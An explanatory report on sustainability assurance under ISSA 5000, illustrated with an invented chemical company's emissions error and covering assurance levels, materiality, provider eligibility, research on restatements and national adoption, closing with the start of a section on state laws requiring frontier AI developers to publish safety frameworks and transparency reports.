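The FRC's 2026 revision lets auditors move the description of their duties to an appendix or replace it with a reference to the FRC's website. This could help readers, because the audit report becomes shorter and the statement that the auditor gives no assurance on the narrative stays in the main text. But a reader who wants to know what the auditor did has to look elsewhere, and the FRC acknowledged in 2025 that it had no direct evidence of how many people use its web page.

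A regulator could test the auditor's wording the way medicine leaflets are tested, by giving 20 investors the chief executive's letter and the auditor's section and asking whether the auditor had checked the company's safety record. If many said yes, auditors could add two sentences: "We compared the revenue figures in the letter with the accounts. We did not check the claim about plant safety."

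## Carrying out an assurance engagement on a sustainability report

An assurance provider has to look for evidence for a claim like "the safest plants in the industry" if it falls within the engagement, whereas an auditor who reads the claim has no such duty. The international standard for assurance on sustainability reports is ISSA 5000, which the IAASB drafted in 2023 and issued in November 2024. It builds on ISAE 3000 (Revised), which covers assurance on almost anything except historical financial information, and ISAE 3410, which covers greenhouse gas statements. FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard* describes ISSA 5000 as the replacement for ISAE 3000 (Revised) in sustainability work, and Ndanu (2025), in *IAASB approves ISSA 5000*, expected it to replace ISAE 3410 as well.

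Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, published the Australian edition of ISSA 5000 as *ASSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). The board changed little, and a provider who complies with its edition can also comply with ISSA 5000. The main addition bans the company's internal auditors from working directly on the provider's team.

By the IAASB's count, the requirements fill 38 pages for limited assurance and 39 for reasonable assurance. The provider therefore follows nearly the same steps at both levels, but investigates much more thoroughly for reasonable assurance.

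Suppose the chemical company publishes a sustainability report. It gives the company's greenhouse gas emissions as 100,000 tonnes, down from 110,000 the year before, and says "we lead our industry in cutting emissions". The true figure is 106,000. Someone left out the Milford plant's December gas bill, which accounts for 4,000 tonnes. Another plant missed 2,000 more because it used an out-of-date conversion factor, the number that turns fuel burned into tonnes emitted. Managers don't know about either mistake.

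### Accepting the work

The provider first checks that the engagement meets certain preconditions. Managers must have a reasonable basis for what they report, and the provider must expect to find enough evidence to support a conclusion. There must be suitable criteria for everything the engagement covers, and readers must be able to see them. The work must also have a rational purpose, which for limited assurance means that the provider expects to obtain a meaningful level of assurance. If the company can't meet these preconditions, the provider must decline unless the law requires them to accept.

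The engagement can cover all or part of the report, but the AUASB requires the provider to consider whether the scope is appropriate. If the company wanted assurance on every plant except Milford, the assurance could easily mislead readers. The provider must also decline the engagement if the company imposes limits that would probably prevent the provider from reaching any conclusion, such as refusing to show fuel bills.

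The company and the assurance provider agree in writing on the scope, the criteria and the level of assurance. They can choose different levels for different parts of the report, with reasonable assurance on the emissions figure and limited assurance on the rest. The company can't easily lower the level later. If a provider working at the reasonable level discovered the missing gas bill, the company might ask to switch to limited assurance. The provider could agree only if there was a reasonable justification, and could not disregard the evidence it had already found.

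Criteria for the emissions figure are easy to find in recognised reporting standards, which specify which sources to count and how to convert fuel use into tonnes of emissions. A provider may presume such criteria are suitable if they appear in law, or if a recognised organisation developed them through a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise.

No standard defines "lead". The company could mean the lowest emissions, the largest cut in tonnes or the largest percentage cut, over one year or ten. When criteria for prose are vague or missing, the AUASB's guidance suggests that the provider can ask the company to develop criteria or drop the sentence. If the company insists on keeping the sentence without criteria, the company can label it as outside the engagement. The provider then treats it as other information, reads it much as an auditor would, and considers whether it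 is misleading enough to affect their conclusion or their willingness to take the job.

Suppose the company chooses to add this definition beneath the sentence: "We made the largest percentage cut since last year among the country's ten largest chemical makers." Two reviewers could now apply the same test. But criteria must also be neutral, and a precise definition can still favor the company. If the company ranked first this year but eighth over the past decade, the provider should ask why it chose a one-year comparison.

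### Materiality for figures and for prose

Companies use "material" to describe topics important enough to report, while assurance providers use it to describe errors large enough to matter to readers. BDO's *New IAASB guidance clarifies the application of materiality under ISSA 5000* says materiality is often misunderstood. If the reporting criteria cover both financial effects on the company and the company's effects on the world, the provider must consider both when judging errors.

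For the emissions figure, the provider sets a threshold of 5,000 tonnes and a lower working threshold, known as performance materiality, of perhaps 3,500. A provider who looked only for single errors of 5,000 tonnes could miss the December bill and the old conversion factor, because each is smaller than that, even though together they come to 6,000. The lower threshold reduces this risk at both levels of assurance, though a 2,000-tonne error could still go undetected.

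The provider can't set a numerical materiality threshold for prose. The standard requires them to "determine" materiality for figures but only to "consider" it for prose, and to record the factors they took into account. OpenTuition, a training site for accountants, explained in a tutorial on the 2023 draft that these factors include whether the text leaves out something readers need, whether extra material obscures the point, whether an error could affect compliance with the law, and how many people the matter affects. IAASB (2026) released further guidance in June on materiality for both prose and figures.

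This leaves more room for disagreement. Two providers who accept the 5,000-tonne threshold will agree that a 6,000-tonne error is material, but they might disagree about whether a boastful sentence is material, even if they have the same facts.

### Assessing what could be wrong

At the limited level, the provider assesses risks for each disclosure as a whole. For example, they might decide that the emissions figure could be too low because managers receive a bonus for cutting emissions. At the reasonable level, they assess risks for each assertion, meaning each separate way in which the figure has to be right. They would consider separately whether the company included every plant, whether it counted all 12 months, whether the meter readings are accurate, and whether it used the current conversion factors. A provider who has asked about the 12 months is much more likely to count the gas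 bills.

At both levels of assurance, the provider has to learn how the company complies with the laws relevant to its sustainability information, and ask managers whether they know of any breaches or fraud that affect that information. If the report covered plant safety, the failed inspection at Milford should come up at this point, provided managers answer truthfully.

The main differences in the work are:

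| Task | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | For each disclosure | For each assertion within a disclosure |
| Understand the company's internal controls | Ask questions | Ask questions, use other procedures and judge whether managers have built a culture of honesty |
| Consider whether managers bypassed controls | No specific tests | Treat this as a high risk of fraud and test managers' adjustments |
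| Compare a figure with what one would expect | Ask managers about large differences and consider their answers | Use a more precise expectation and obtain evidence for managers' answers |
| Trace figures to the company's records | Required | Required |
| Test the highest risks in detail | No specific requirement | Required |
| Ask outsiders to confirm facts | No specific requirement | Must consider it |

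### Testing the 100,000 tonnes

At either level, the provider traces the 100,000 tonnes to the company's records. This doesn't reveal the missing bill, because the company's spreadsheet omits it and still adds up correctly.

The provider then estimates what the figure should be. Production fell by 4 percent, so emissions should have fallen from 110,000 tonnes to about 105,600. The reported figure is 5,600 tonnes lower than that, which is more than the threshold. Managers explain that Milford installed a more efficient boiler.

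A provider giving limited assurance who finds this answer plausible, and sees nothing to contradict it, might stop there and issue a clean conclusion on a figure that is 6,000 tonnes too low. A more sceptical provider might investigate further. Even at the limited level, a provider who comes to believe that the report may be materially wrong must keep working until they have settled the question. Providers could reasonably disagree about whether the boiler story justifies that belief, which is one reason limited assurance varies so much in practice.

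A provider giving reasonable assurance can't rely on the explanation alone. They ask for the boiler's records and find that Milford switched it on in November, too late to save 5,600 tonnes. They then ask the gas supplier to confirm its monthly deliveries. The supplier lists 12, but the company's spreadsheet has only 11. When the provider recalculates the other plants' emissions, they also find the old conversion factor.

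The provider keeps a list of all errors except clearly trivial ones and asks managers to correct them. The two errors are material together but not separately, so the company has to fix at least one of them to get a clean opinion on the figure. If it adds the December bill but refuses to update the factor, the reported figure becomes 104,000 tonnes. The remaining understatement of 2,000 tonnes is well under the materiality threshold.

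The provider must still find out why managers refused to correct the error. If they just didn't want to repeat the calculation, the remaining error is probably immaterial. If the correct figure would cost the chief executive a bonus, the provider has to consider fraud and can't judge the error by its size alone.

### Why the sentence is harder

The best of the company's nine rivals cut its emissions by 7 percent. Whether the company leads depends on which emissions figure the provider accepts:

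| | As first reported | With the December bill | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes) | 100,000 | 104,000 | 106,000 |
| Change since last year | −9.1% | −5.5% | −3.6% |
| Change per unit of product | −5.3% | −1.5% | +0.4% |
| Largest cut of the ten? | Yes | No | No |

To beat 7 percent, the company needed emissions below 102,300 tonnes. An error of 2,300 tonnes, less than half the 5,000-tonne threshold for the figure itself, is enough to make the sentence false. A provider who reused that threshold for the sentence could correctly accept the figure and then accept a false claim that depends on it.

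At the limited level, the provider might ask managers how they compared the ten companies, look up the rivals' published reports and recalculate the percentages. These checks would seem to confirm the sentence, because 9.1 is more than 7. A provider who had accepted the boiler explanation would therefore approve a false sentence as well as a wrong figure.

At the reasonable level, the provider already knows that the company cut its emissions by less than 7 percent, and asks the company to delete the sentence. If the best rival had managed only 3 percent, the provider would need persuasive evidence about nine other companies, which might count different sources or use different conversion factors. The provider can read the rivals' reports but has no right to see their gas bills. The AUASB requires providers to evaluate whether outside information is reliable. A provider that can't get enough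 evidence on a material point has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw, so it may be simpler to persuade the company to cut the sentence.

A true percentage can also mislead. With both errors corrected, the company's emissions fell by 3.6 percent, but its production fell by 4 percent, so its emissions per unit of production did not fall. According to the AUASB's guidance, comparisons between years may be inappropriate if the company's operations, conversion factors or methods have changed significantly. A provider should therefore ask whether readers need to know about production to understand the fall in emissions.

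How far the provider can object to misleading presentation depends on the reporting framework. Under a fair presentation framework, they must consider the report's overall structure and content, and whether it represents the facts fairly. They could object if the company celebrated the fall in emissions on page 1 and mentioned the fall in production in a footnote on page 80. Under a compliance framework, the provider mainly checks whether the company followed the stated rules. They don't have to assess fairness, but if they conclude that the report is misleading, they must discuss this with managers and decide whether to tell readers.

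The company might also leave out a whole topic, such as safety at Milford. An auditor reading an annual report may have no grounds to object, but an assurance provider has to understand how the company chose its topics. One of the AUASB's examples of a misstatement that can result from fraud or bias is leaving out unfavourable matters that are material to readers. The provider still has a much stronger case for objecting if the criteria require the company to report failed inspections.

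The company could solve most of these problems by rewriting the sentence as "Our emissions fell by 3.6 percent, slightly less than our production." The provider can check both figures against the company's own records. The new version also follows the plain English principle of using definite, concrete words, so it is easier to understand as well as to check.

### Plans and forecasts

Suppose the company also promises in the report to halve its emissions by 2035. No one can check this against records, because the cut hasn't happened yet. The criteria should therefore cover the basis for the company's assumptions, how uncertain they are and how the company turns them into a forecast.

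A provider giving limited assurance checks that managers followed the criteria, that their method is appropriate and consistent, and that any changes since last year make sense. They then consider whether to do more. For reasonable assurance, the provider must also do at least one of the following:

- test the method, assumptions and data behind the forecast
- produce their own estimate or range to compare with the company's
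- look at what has happened since, up to the date of the assurance report

If the plan depends on installing hydrogen boilers at Milford by 2031, the provider might check whether the board has approved the spending and compare the assumed price with suppliers' quotes. If the company then cancels its order for the boilers, that is strong evidence against the forecast.

The provider also has to consider the assumptions together. A low hydrogen price, rapid construction and weak demand for chemicals might each be reasonable, but if every assumption makes the target look easier to reach, managers may be biased.

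This work does not show that emissions will halve. According to notes from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), the final standard adds wording to the report to make clear that the provider does not assure the outcome of forward-looking information. The inherent limitations section of the IAASB's model report warns that a company's climate plan may assume events that are "not necessarily expected to occur". It also warns that companies may be hard to compare because they use different methods to estimate emissions from suppliers and customers. A warning like this would cast doubt on a claim to lead the industry, at least if the claim covered those emissions.

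### What the provider publishes

The assurance report opens with the conclusion, under a heading that gives its type. In the invented case, the provider giving limited assurance could write that nothing had come to their attention to suggest a material misstatement, even though the figure was 6,000 tonnes too low. The provider giving reasonable assurance would issue a positive opinion only after the company corrected the figure and dealt with the sentence.

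If the company refused, the second provider would have to modify the opinion. In a qualified opinion, the provider would say that the report was fairly presented "except for" the emissions figure and the sentence, and explain both problems below. If the problem was pervasive, for example because it affected much of the report or was fundamental to understanding it, the provider would instead give an adverse opinion, saying that the report as a whole did not meet the criteria. An error of 6,000 tonnes would probably lead to a qualified opinion in a long report on many topics, but might justify an adverse one in a short report only about emissions. The provider can't avoid this choice by adding a paragraph that only draws attention to the problem.

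The summary of work in a limited assurance report must be detailed enough for readers to understand how much assurance they are getting. For example, a provider might write, "We asked managers why emissions fell by more than production. We did not inspect fuel bills or contact suppliers." This would show readers how little work supported the conclusion. In its model reports, the IAASB's staff left most of this section for providers to write, partly because they feared that ready-made wording would become boilerplate.

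A reasonable assurance report doesn't have to summarise the work done. The standard's list of minimum contents also doesn't require the provider to describe the hardest judgements, whether the assurance is limited or reasonable. According to the XRB, a member of the body that oversees the IAASB had wanted assurance reports to cover "Key Matters". Without such a section, someone who reads a clean opinion on the corrected report won't learn that the first draft understated emissions by 6,000 tonnes.

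### Who may provide assurance

Accountants, engineers and other specialists can use ISSA 5000 if they meet two main conditions. Their firm must run a system of quality management that meets ISQM 1, the international standard for audit firms, or rules at least as demanding. They must also follow the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), or rules at least as demanding. An appropriate authority, not the provider, must decide whether other rules are demanding enough, and the assurance report must name both those rules and the authority.

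The part of the code that covers this work is called IESSA. IAASB and IESBA's *ISSA 5000 and IESSA* explains that IESSA's independence rules build on those for audits of financial statements. IESSA takes effect at the same time as ISSA 5000, except for certain provisions on information from a company's suppliers and customers, which take effect in July 2028. Independence matters for every kind of provider. For example, an engineering consultancy that had calculated the 100,000 tonnes would be checking its own work if it also gave the assurance.

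The person who leads the engagement needs extensive training and practice in assurance, and must know enough about sustainability to take responsibility for the conclusion. Accountants can argue convincingly that they have the assurance skills, because they are used to testing evidence and doubting managers' explanations. If their firm also audits the company's accounts, it might notice that Milford paid for gas in December. Engineers have a good claim to the sustainability knowledge. One who knew boilers might have doubted immediately that a new one could save 5,600 tonnes.

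Assurance providers from different fields can hire each other as experts. The provider that hires an expert must check the expert's competence and objectivity, understand the field well enough to judge the work, and remain solely responsible for the conclusion. The assurance report normally can't name the expert, so readers may not learn who assessed a technical item such as a boiler.

Accountants and other providers, such as engineering firms, compete on formally equal terms. IAASB and IESBA say international securities regulators and the Financial Stability Board wanted this. In practice, accountants probably find it easier to qualify because many already work under ISQM 1 and the IESBA code. An engineering firm may have to adopt both or find an authority that accepts the firm's own rules.

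### The law in late 2026

ISSA 5000 applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for a company whose year starts in January, it will first apply to the 2027 report. In November 2025, the IAASB counted five places that had adopted it. By September 2026, the IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* listed 24, including Brazil, Canada, Japan and South Africa, though some have later starting dates.

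A country can adopt ISSA 5000 without requiring companies to buy assurance. The FRC (2025) issued Britain's version for voluntary use in November 2025, and the versions in China and Japan are also voluntary for now. In the United States, the accountants' professional body is bringing its own standards closer to ISSA 5000.

The European Union requires limited assurance from companies that are still large enough to report. It has dropped its plan to require reasonable assurance later, although a company can still choose that higher level. According to the IAASB, the European Commission is developing rules for mandatory limited assurance based on ISSA 5000. Austria, France, Spain and several other countries are waiting for those rules before deciding whether to adopt the standard.

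Australia is still moving towards reasonable assurance. Its edition of the standard applies to periods beginning on or after 1 January 2025. The accountancy firm Pitcher Partners explains that a second standard, ASSA 5010, phases in limited and then reasonable assurance for mandatory climate reports. The phasing covers financial years that start before July 2030. AUASB's *Standards on Sustainability Assurance* lists the current version of that timetable as operative from 1 January 2026.

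Under California's SB 253, enacted in 2023, the required level of assurance is also due to rise. The law covers US companies with annual revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state. It requires limited assurance of a company's direct emissions and those from the energy it buys from 2026, and reasonable assurance from 2030. Emissions from suppliers and customers need only limited assurance, starting in 2030. The state's Air Resources Board announced in December 2024 that it would not penalise companies for incomplete first reports if they acted in good faith.

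If the chemical company were large enough to fall under SB 253, an assurance provider would eventually have to check the evidence behind the boiler story. But the law requires assurance only for emissions data, so the company could still publish "we lead our industry in cutting emissions" elsewhere in its report without anyone testing the claim.

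## Judging what sustainability assurance adds

A company can buy careful assurance that doesn't cover the claim a reader cares about. Kamp-Roelands's *The CSRD* compares assurance reports for 2023 and 2024 from 75 companies listed in the Netherlands. It reports that Shell's assurance for 2023 covered only its carbon dioxide figures, so a reader worried about worker safety would have learned nothing from it. A reader therefore has to find out what the provider examined before asking whether the assurance was useful.

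### How to read an assurance report

| Question | Where to look | Cause for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assurance cover the claim? | The opening paragraphs and any list of pages, symbols or figures | The claim isn't listed, or only this year's figure is |
| What did the provider test it against? | The criteria named in the conclusion | The company wrote them itself, or they don't define the key word |
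| How much work did the provider do? | The wording of the conclusion and the summary of work | The level isn't stated, or the provider mostly questioned managers |
| Who hired the provider, and who may rely on the result? | The addressee and any paragraphs on independence or intended use | The provider helped prepare the information, or accepts responsibility only to the company |
| Did the provider flag a problem? | Any qualification or "emphasis of matter" | The warning could appear in any company's report |
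| What did the company leave out? | Its explanation of how it chose its topics, last year's report and competitors' reports | A topic has disappeared, or only competitors cover it |

An emphasis of matter is a paragraph in which the assurance provider draws attention to something the company has already disclosed, without changing the conclusion. The IAASB's *Additional Illustrations of Assurance Reports on Sustainability Information* (2025) lists model reports that have separate paragraphs for emphasis of matter, inherent limitations and the summary of work, so a reader can find each one quickly.

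Suppose an investor reads that the chemical company cut its emissions from 110,000 tonnes to 100,000. The provider may have checked only this year's figure. If the company overstated last year's emissions, the cut will look too large even if this year's figure is right. Accountancy Europe's *ESRS sustainability statements* (2025) lists prior-year figures among the items that providers said they had not covered in the first reports under the EU's new rules. EY's *CSRD Barometer 2026* (2026) reports that some providers still excluded them a year later.

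The investor should also read the criteria. In 2023, 16 of the 45 Dutch-listed companies with assurance had their information tested only against criteria they had written themselves. Such criteria can be sensible, but the provider's conclusion can't be more useful than the criteria it relies on.

Unilever's 2024 annual report shows why the addressee matters. KPMG let Unilever publish the assurance report to show that it had obtained one. But KPMG wrote the report for the company alone, and warned that anyone else who relied on it "will do so at its own risk". An investor can still treat the report as evidence, but should not expect KPMG to accept responsibility if it is wrong. PwC, which provided the assurance the year before, had singled out emissions from suppliers and customers as needing particular attention, but KPMG's report had no such section.

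### Who buys assurance, and at what level

The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) surveys about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions. Three-quarters of them obtained assurance on at least some of their sustainability information for 2024, up from 73 percent the year before, according to IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026). Most of this was limited assurance. Audit firms carried out 59 percent of the engagements worldwide but only 32 percent in the United States, where consultants and engineers have a larger share of the market.

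In the Dutch figures, 59 of the 63 companies with assurance for 2024 had limited assurance only, and the other four had a mixture of limited and reasonable assurance.

In the United States the labels used to be much less consistent. *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices* (Michelon, Patten and Romi, 2018) examined 1,200 sustainability reports by companies in the S&P 500 index from 2010 to 2014. Of the 290 with assurance, 179 had limited assurance, 29 reasonable and 23 "moderate". In the other 59, the provider did not specify a level.

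Companies seem to buy assurance largely for their reputation. *Assurance on sustainability reports* (Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua, 2009) covers 2,113 companies in 31 countries that published sustainability reports between 2002 and 2004. Those with more need to appear credible were more likely to pay for assurance, and for this purpose it didn't matter whether the provider was an accountant. Companies were more likely to choose an audit firm in countries where business traditionally answers to workers and communities as well as shareholders.

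In *ESG Assurance in the United States*, Brandon Gipper, Samantha Ross and Shawn Shi found a different motive. Between 2010 and 2020, the share of S&P 500 companies with an assured report rose from 16 to 46 percent, partly because more companies published reports. Among those that did, the share with assurance rose from about 42 to 61 percent. The main drivers were competitors' behaviour and the adoption of reporting frameworks, while the company characteristics that earlier researchers had emphasised played a minor part. If a company buys assurance because its competitors have it, readers can learn little from the purchase about how reliable that company's own figures are.

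### Managerial capture and the effect of common rules

When assurance is voluntary, the company under review decides what the provider examines, at what level of assurance and for whom. It also chooses and pays the provider, who wants to be hired again. Critics call this managerial capture and argue that assurance can serve managers, who get a seal of approval, more than the workers, neighbours and investors who need to know whether the report is true.

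*Seeking legitimacy for new assurance forms* (2011) gives the critics some support. It is a case study of a large professional services firm that was trying to establish sustainability assurance as a respectable service. According to Michelon and colleagues, the study found that the firm's practitioners deliberately showed clients how poor their data was, partly to prove that the service was worth buying. It also found that they reworded their public statements because outside readers had responded so little. Managers benefit from hearing that their data is poor, but a reader who sees only the final statement may never find out.

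Defenders of assurance reply that laws and common standards take many of these choices away from the company. The Dutch reports allow a partial test of this claim, because most of the companies moved to the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) between 2023 and 2024. Under the CSRD, an assurance provider must examine all the mandatory information against one set of standards.

| Feature of the assurance report | 2023 (45 reports) | 2024 (63 reports) |
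|---|---|---|
| Covers only selected figures | 15 | 4 |
| Uses only the company's own criteria | 16 | 3 |
| Gives reasonable assurance on at least some information | 8 | 4 |
| Addressed only to the executive or management board | 3 | 10 |
| Addressed explicitly to wider stakeholders | 0 | 0 |
| Includes a section on the matters that needed most attention | 8 | 1 |

The defenders are right about scope and criteria. A Dutch company that follows the directive can no longer easily have only its most flattering figures checked. But the companies that had gone beyond the legal minimum moved down towards it, and all three that had reasonable assurance on everything in 2023 had given it up by 2024. Readers outside the company also gained no standing, and more providers addressed their reports to managers alone. Kamp-Roelands suggests that some of these providers were trying to limit their legal liability.

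The directive also leaves companies to decide which topics are significant enough to report, though the assurance provider must now examine how they made that decision. This helps only if the provider is independent. *CSRD assurance* (2026), a review by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, warns that a firm that has advised a company on choosing its topics would be reviewing its own work. Existing rules generally prevented this at the large listed companies that reported first.

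The Dutch comparison is an imperfect test of compulsion, because the Netherlands had not yet written the directive into its own law. Two companies, Azerion and Flow Traders, gave that as their reason for having no assurance. But 57 of the 65 companies within the directive's scope still got assurance on the information it requires, perhaps because they expected the directive to become law soon.

### Why companies with assurance correct more figures

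Researchers studying whether assurance makes reports more accurate can rarely check published figures against the true values, so they count restatements, where a company changes a figure it has already published. Some restatements correct errors, while others follow a change of method, such as counting emissions from a wider group of suppliers.

Three studies of sustainability reports found that assurance went with more restatements. This may seem surprising, because when a company restates its audited accounts, people usually conclude that the auditor missed something. *Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019), by Brian Ballou and three co-researchers, describes one of the studies. Another, *Restatement of CSR Reports* (2021), by Pinnuck, Ranasinghe and colleagues, looked at the world's 250 largest companies.

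| Study | Reports examined | Share with a restatement | Link with assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Accountancy | 2,339 from 42 countries | 20% | Odds of correcting an error 1.87 times as high |
| Michelon and colleagues | 1,200 from the US, 2010–2014 | 15% | Odds of correcting an error 3.77 times as high |
| Pinnuck and colleagues | Reports by the 250 largest companies, 2006–2013 | More than a third | Restatements more common |

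Odds differ from probabilities. If 5 percent of reports without assurance correct an error, the odds of a correction are 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 3.77 gives a probability of about 17 percent, a little over three times the original 5 percent.

The chemical company's missing gas bill shows how better checking can produce more restatements. The provider giving limited assurance might overlook the bill this year and find it next year, and the company would then publish a correction. A competitor without assurance could make the same mistake and never discover it. Anyone counting restatements would then record an error only at the company with assurance.

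Something similar happened at Givaudan, a maker of flavours and fragrances. In 2015 it corrected its 2014 figures for energy, carbon dioxide, groundwater and other items, and said EY's assurance work had found the mistakes. Ballou and his co-researchers treat restatements in general as improvements, though in the same article they advise accounting firms on how to use the findings to win clients.

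A less favorable explanation is that companies with messy data are more likely to hire an assurance provider. Their reports would then contain more errors to correct, whether or not the provider found them.

Michelon and colleagues propose a third explanation, that providers want corrections to be visible because visible corrections advertise the need for assurance. The odds of restating figures by less than 5 percent were 2.80 times as high for companies with assurance, and one company published a correction of 0.02 percent. Companies were no more likely to replace their provider after a restatement, and providers whose clients had restated were more likely to gain clients the following year. Share prices did not react noticeably to restatements. All of this fits the advertising theory, but clients might also stay with a provider because it does thorough work. The link between assurance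 and tiny corrections held only for consultants, who did most of the American work, and accountants may have been following the habit from financial audits of ignoring small differences.

The direction of the corrections could help to separate these explanations. A company has little reason to volunteer that it exaggerated its performance, so if assurance leads to more corrections that make past performance look worse, the provider is probably finding real errors. Pinnuck and colleagues found this pattern among the largest companies, but Michelon and colleagues found that assurance in the United States was linked about equally to corrections in either direction.

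The evidence is also mixed on whether better checking reduces errors over time. Ballou and his co-researchers found that accounting firms helped prevent errors from recurring, while other providers did not. But in the United States, restatements were still more common at companies that had had assurance in earlier years. In the study by Pinnuck and colleagues, nearly half of the companies restated at least four times in eight years, and the typical restated figure changed by almost 10 percent. The researchers attribute this mainly to improvements in information systems, not deliberate exaggeration.

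Detection probably accounts for a good part of the link, since there are documented cases of providers finding errors. But restatements don't show how many errors remain, and they are hard to use for comparing kinds of provider. In *Choice of assurance provider and impact on quality of sustainability reporting*, Bentley-Goode, Simnett and colleagues used data from 32 countries and found more restatements where accounting firms gave the assurance, which favours accounting firms only if more restatements are a good sign.

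### Companies that choose assurance may already be different

A company that chooses to pay for assurance may differ from its competitors in ways that also affect its figures. It might be larger, publish more numbers or employ a conscientious sustainability manager who would have corrected mistakes anyway. In the American sample, 34 percent of reports with assurance contained a restatement, compared with 9 percent of those without, but assurance may not have caused all of the difference.

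Michelon and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by matching. They used companies' known characteristics to estimate how likely each one was to buy assurance, then paired each report that had it with a similar report that did not. In the resulting 186 pairs, restatements were still more common among the reports with assurance, which makes size or industry an unlikely explanation. But matching can't control for how conscientious a company's managers are, because no database records that.

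A legal requirement can provide a better comparison because it takes the choice away from the company. Companies with 1,050 employees, just above one of the EU's thresholds for compulsory reporting, are probably much like those with 950, so a researcher could compare the accuracy of their figures. But many of the smaller companies may stop publishing, so the researcher would need an outside source for both groups, such as official records of emissions from individual plants. The result would show the combined effect of compulsory reporting and compulsory assurance.

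### The first reports under the EU directive

Many companies had never had their sustainability information checked before 2024, so we would expect assurance providers to have found many problems. IFAC's *Sustainability Assurance* (2024) had warned that some conclusions might be modified.

Assurance providers rarely qualified their conclusions. The AMF's *CSRD* (2025), a study by France's markets regulator, covered 91 companies. Each company's provider gave one conclusion on how the company had chosen its topics and another on whether it had followed the EU reporting standards. Only three of the 182 conclusions were qualified. None of the 63 reports in the Dutch sample had a qualified conclusion. Accountancy Europe lists reasons why providers elsewhere did qualify conclusions, such as missing figures, reliance on unverified data from third parties and inaccurate reporting of emissions from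 suppliers and customers.

Providers used emphasis paragraphs instead. Fifty-nine of the 63 Dutch reports had one, up from two the year before. Most were standard warnings that the choice of topics was subjective or that some data was uncertain. In France, 89 percent of providers used them to draw attention to some aspect of the company's compliance with the standards, and about half of those paragraphs were generic. A warning that nearly every company receives doesn't help a reader decide which company to doubt.

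As with the Australian auditors who never publicly reported a misstatement, clean conclusions could mean that companies fixed their errors before publication or that providers missed them. Here, there is direct evidence that some companies fixed errors. The AFM looked at the work of six Dutch audit firms and found cases where the assurance team had got a company to improve its choice of topics, apply the standards correctly or add emissions it had left out. Readers of the final reports would not have known about these changes. The AFM does not give the number of cases, so we know that assurance can improve a report, but not how often it does.

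There is also evidence that providers missed errors. EY followed 196 companies into their second year under the new standards, and 83 of them (42 percent) corrected errors in figures from an earlier period. Clean conclusions were common in the first year, so many of those figures had probably been assured.

EY, which sells assurance, presents the corrections as a sign of maturing data. That is fair for the second year, since a company that finds and admits an error has improved its report, but the corrections are less reassuring about the first year. The providers did not necessarily do anything wrong, because limited assurance allows fairly light checks and some of the errors may have been too small to matter. EY's total would count a correction of a tenth of a percent the same as one that doubled a figure. If regulators required companies to state the size of each correction and whether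 a provider had assured the original figure, readers could judge how much the first year's assurance had added.

Sustainability assurance is cheap compared with a financial audit. In France, the assurance fee averaged 8 percent of a company's total audit fees, with a range of 1 to 25 percent. Fees that low probably don't cover inspecting every plant.

### Whether readers can tell the levels apart

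Limited assurance is useful only to readers who know that it is limited. Simnett (2012), in *Assurance of sustainability reports*, called for experiments on how much assurance readers think a limited-assurance report gives them, and whether different wording would change their impression.

The labels have given readers reason to be confused. In its 2013 sustainability report, the chemical company Dow explained that "limited" assurance under one standard was equivalent to "moderate" assurance under another, so its level had not changed from earlier years. Without this explanation, a reader could easily have thought the level had changed. Michelon and colleagues suspect that some of the consultants who wrote "reasonable" meant the level that accountants call "limited".

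Assurance providers may also be less strict about sustainability figures than auditors are about accounts, though readers may assume the standard is the same. Michelon and colleagues describe an experiment in which Moroney and Trotman asked 82 audit managers at the four largest firms about an uncorrected difference of 6.6 percent. The managers were more likely to call it material in a set of accounts than in a report on water use. Two clean conclusions can therefore reflect different tolerances for error. The AFM found that Dutch firms also used different ranges when setting materiality for sustainability information.

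A fair test of readers would vary only the level of assurance. Half the participants would see the chemical company's emissions figure with a limited assurance report, and half would see it with a reasonable assurance report. Researchers would then ask them whether the provider had confirmed the gas deliveries with the supplier, and how likely the provider was to have found a missing monthly bill. If both groups gave much the same answers, readers would not be learning the difference between the two levels from the reports' wording.

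## Current duties to publish and review AI safety documents

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish safety documents or submit them to officials. Only Illinois requires an outsider to audit compliance, and not before 2028. Until then, readers depend mostly on reviews that developers choose to allow.

### What developers must publish or submit, and when

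The state laws are closely related, and California's SB 53 came first. They place their heaviest duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and that train "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws address catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

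California's duties have applied since January 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces the main section of the law. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information can serve as the report. Normally every three months, the developer must also send a state office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company.

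New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the negotiated amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

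The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its two main duties, to publish a framework and to hire an auditor, don't apply to large developers until 1 January 2028. In 2027 they must file a statement with the state emergency agency that identifies the company and its owners. The duty to publish a transparency report with each new model has no later starting date, so it also seems to apply from 2027.

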